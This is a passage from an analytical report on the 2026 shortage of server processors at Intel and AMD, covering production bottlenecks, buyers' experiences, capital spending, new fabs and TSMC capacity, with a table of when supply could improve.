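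For Xeon 6, the scarcest part sets the limit. The 128-core Xeon 6980P has three computing dies and two input/output dies on one substrate. With K computing dies, J input/output dies and S substrates, Intel can build

X = min(K/3, J/2, S)

processors. Suppose it has 2,700 good computing dies, 2,400 input/output dies and 1,000 substrates. It can build 900 processors, because it runs out of computing dies. If it uses idle Intel 7 capacity to make 20% more input/output dies, it can still build only 900. If it makes 20% more computing dies instead, it has enough for 1,080 processors, but now it runs out of substrates after 1,000. Output rises by only 11%. Intel has to improve Intel 3 and get more substrates at the same time.

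AMD may gain more from the PC slump than Intel does. Intel's Arrow Lake and AMD's dense Turin server chips both use TSMC's 3 nm technology. If Intel orders fewer Arrow Lake wafers, TSMC could sell that capacity to AMD or another customer, though existing contracts may prevent or delay this.

### Not every server buyer saw a shortage

In July, Inventec, a large Taiwanese maker of server motherboards, warned that gaps in memory and CPU supply would widen from the third quarter and could reduce shipments, according to Lee (2026), in *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26*. Unlike PC makers in spring, some server companies had a reason not to talk about shortages. A supply-chain source said they were reluctant because they feared that their suppliers would send the parts to someone else.

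Total server CPU shipments grew 4% from the second quarter to the third, so Inventec's warning did not come true for processors across the industry. A single manufacturer could still have shipped fewer servers, and 4% growth was far too little to meet the demand Intel described. In September, Tan said Intel could supply only about half of the processors its customers wanted, according to Insider Monkey's *Intel (INTC) Can Fill Only Half its CPU Orders*.

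If Tan's estimate applied to server chips alone, the unmet demand would be about as large as Intel's data-center sales of $7.3 billion a quarter. In April, Zinsner had put unfilled Xeon demand at $1 billion or more. Buyers tend to order too much in a shortage, so Tan's figure probably overstates how many processors they would have bought if supply had doubled.

A senior executive at an American company that builds systems with Intel chips told CRN in October that he had not seen the shortages Intel described. He suspected that OEMs such as Dell and Supermicro had received enough processors for the ordinary businesses his company serves. He said these customers order on a fairly predictable schedule, while hyperscalers ask for everything available and then ask for more. His customers were not yet building data centers for AI agents, though he expected more AI work to move to their own machines.

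The executive spoke to CRN anonymously and for only one company, but his explanation fits the way Intel divides its output. A shortage may not affect a buyer whose supplier planned for its order months earlier. It mainly affects buyers who want more than their allocation, which in 2026 were mostly the companies building AI data centers. It can also affect small buyers that lack the support of a strong OEM. Alexey Stolyar of International Computer Concepts, another company that builds systems with Intel chips, said that Intel, AMD and Nvidia were all pursuing the largest deals and giving less attention to companies like his.

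AMD's customers also faced shortages, though Su avoided saying how large they were. An analyst asked in November whether demand would exceed supply if AMD could get more parts. She said AMD was working with suppliers to secure wafers, substrates, packaging and memory, and that she expected its server business to keep growing. Jon Peddie Research wrote that demand for server CPUs in general still exceeded supply.

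### New money and new factories

Intel's first large investment of 2026, announced by April, was a $14.2 billion deal to buy back the 49% of Fab 34 that it did not own. The fab, in Ireland, is the main site for Intel 4 and Intel 3. TrendForce, relaying Commercial Times, described the purchase as a way for Intel to regain control of its capacity, though Intel already ran the factory. The purchase does not add capacity by itself, but it lets Intel keep all of the fab's profits, which makes expanding the site more worthwhile.

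In July, Intel raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to more than $20 billion and expected to spend significantly more in 2027. Tan and Zinsner said it was ordering tools, building clean rooms faster, and securing substrates and memory. Zinsner said the vast majority of the 2027 spending would go to American sites, so most of that money will not expand Fab 34 in Ireland, where Intel makes the Xeon 6 computing dies. It is better suited to raising output of 18A and preparing for 14A, Intel's next major process.

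To help pay for this, Intel sold new shares in August. CRN put the sale at $20 billion, while *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) gives $23 billion. Both amounts are probably correct, because the banks that manage a share sale can usually buy up to 15% more shares than the company first offered. If they bought the full 15%, that added $3 billion to a $20 billion offering.

In October, Tan expected Intel's capital spending and its commitments to buy important components to rise significantly over the next several quarters. Intel had also begun to install equipment in Fab 62, one of its new factories in Arizona, according to a 22 October headline on HardverFokusz.hu. A new fab usually takes at least a year to go from installing its first tools to large-scale production, so Fab 62 is unlikely to relieve the shortage before late 2027.

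TSMC was expanding N3, its family of 3 nm processes, because demand for CPUs and for custom AI chips was rising at the same time. This was a departure for TSMC, which had not normally added capacity to a process once it had reached its planned size, as TrendForce reported in April. Intel and AMD both sell processors that use N3, but Nvidia's new Vera server CPU uses it too, so the additional wafers will not all go to the two x86 companies.

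TrendForce gave no date for the new N3 output. New machines take months to arrive and install, so an expansion that began in spring 2026 would probably add few chips before 2027.

AMD's newest EPYC chips, called Venice, use TSMC's separate 2 nm process, so they can add to supply sooner. Su said AMD had begun selling Venice in the third quarter, the first OEM servers would arrive in the fourth, and cloud companies planned to offer Venice to their customers in early 2027. Computer makers had committed to more than 240 Venice models, 20% more than for Turin. But AMD has to split its 2 nm wafers between Venice and its newest accelerators.

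The table lists these changes by when they could increase chip supply. The dates for N3 and Fab 62 are estimates based on how long such projects usually take.

| Change | Processors that could benefit | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|
| Better yields and cycle times on Intel 3 | Xeon 6 | Gradual, already under way in October 2026 |
| Restart of Fab 28 | Older Xeons, Raptor Lake | Restart expected around 1 November 2026, with lost sales into the first quarter of 2027 |
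| Growing production of Venice | 6th Gen EPYC | First OEM servers in the fourth quarter of 2026, cloud services in early 2027 |
| TSMC's N3 expansion | Dense Turin, Nvidia's Vera | Probably from 2027 |
| Equipment for Fab 62 | Future Intel chips | Probably late 2027 or later |
| Intel 14A | Future Intel chips | First limited production in the second half of 2027, large volumes in 2028 |

Demand may grow while these projects are under way. In April, institutional investors told Commercial Times that CPU supply would stay very tight through 2027. In October, Intel said the server CPU market could grow to $200 billion over the next five years, according to a Korean report by 권 (2026), *인텔 "서버 CPU 수요 급증에 생산능력 확대 주력"*. In May, AMD had forecast more than $120 billion in 2030. Like AMD, Intel has an interest in a high forecast, especially while it is raising money for factories. Intel expected industry-wide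 server CPU unit sales to grow by a strong double-digit percentage in both 2026 and 2027, and to keep growing into 2028, when it plans to make 14A chips in large volumes.
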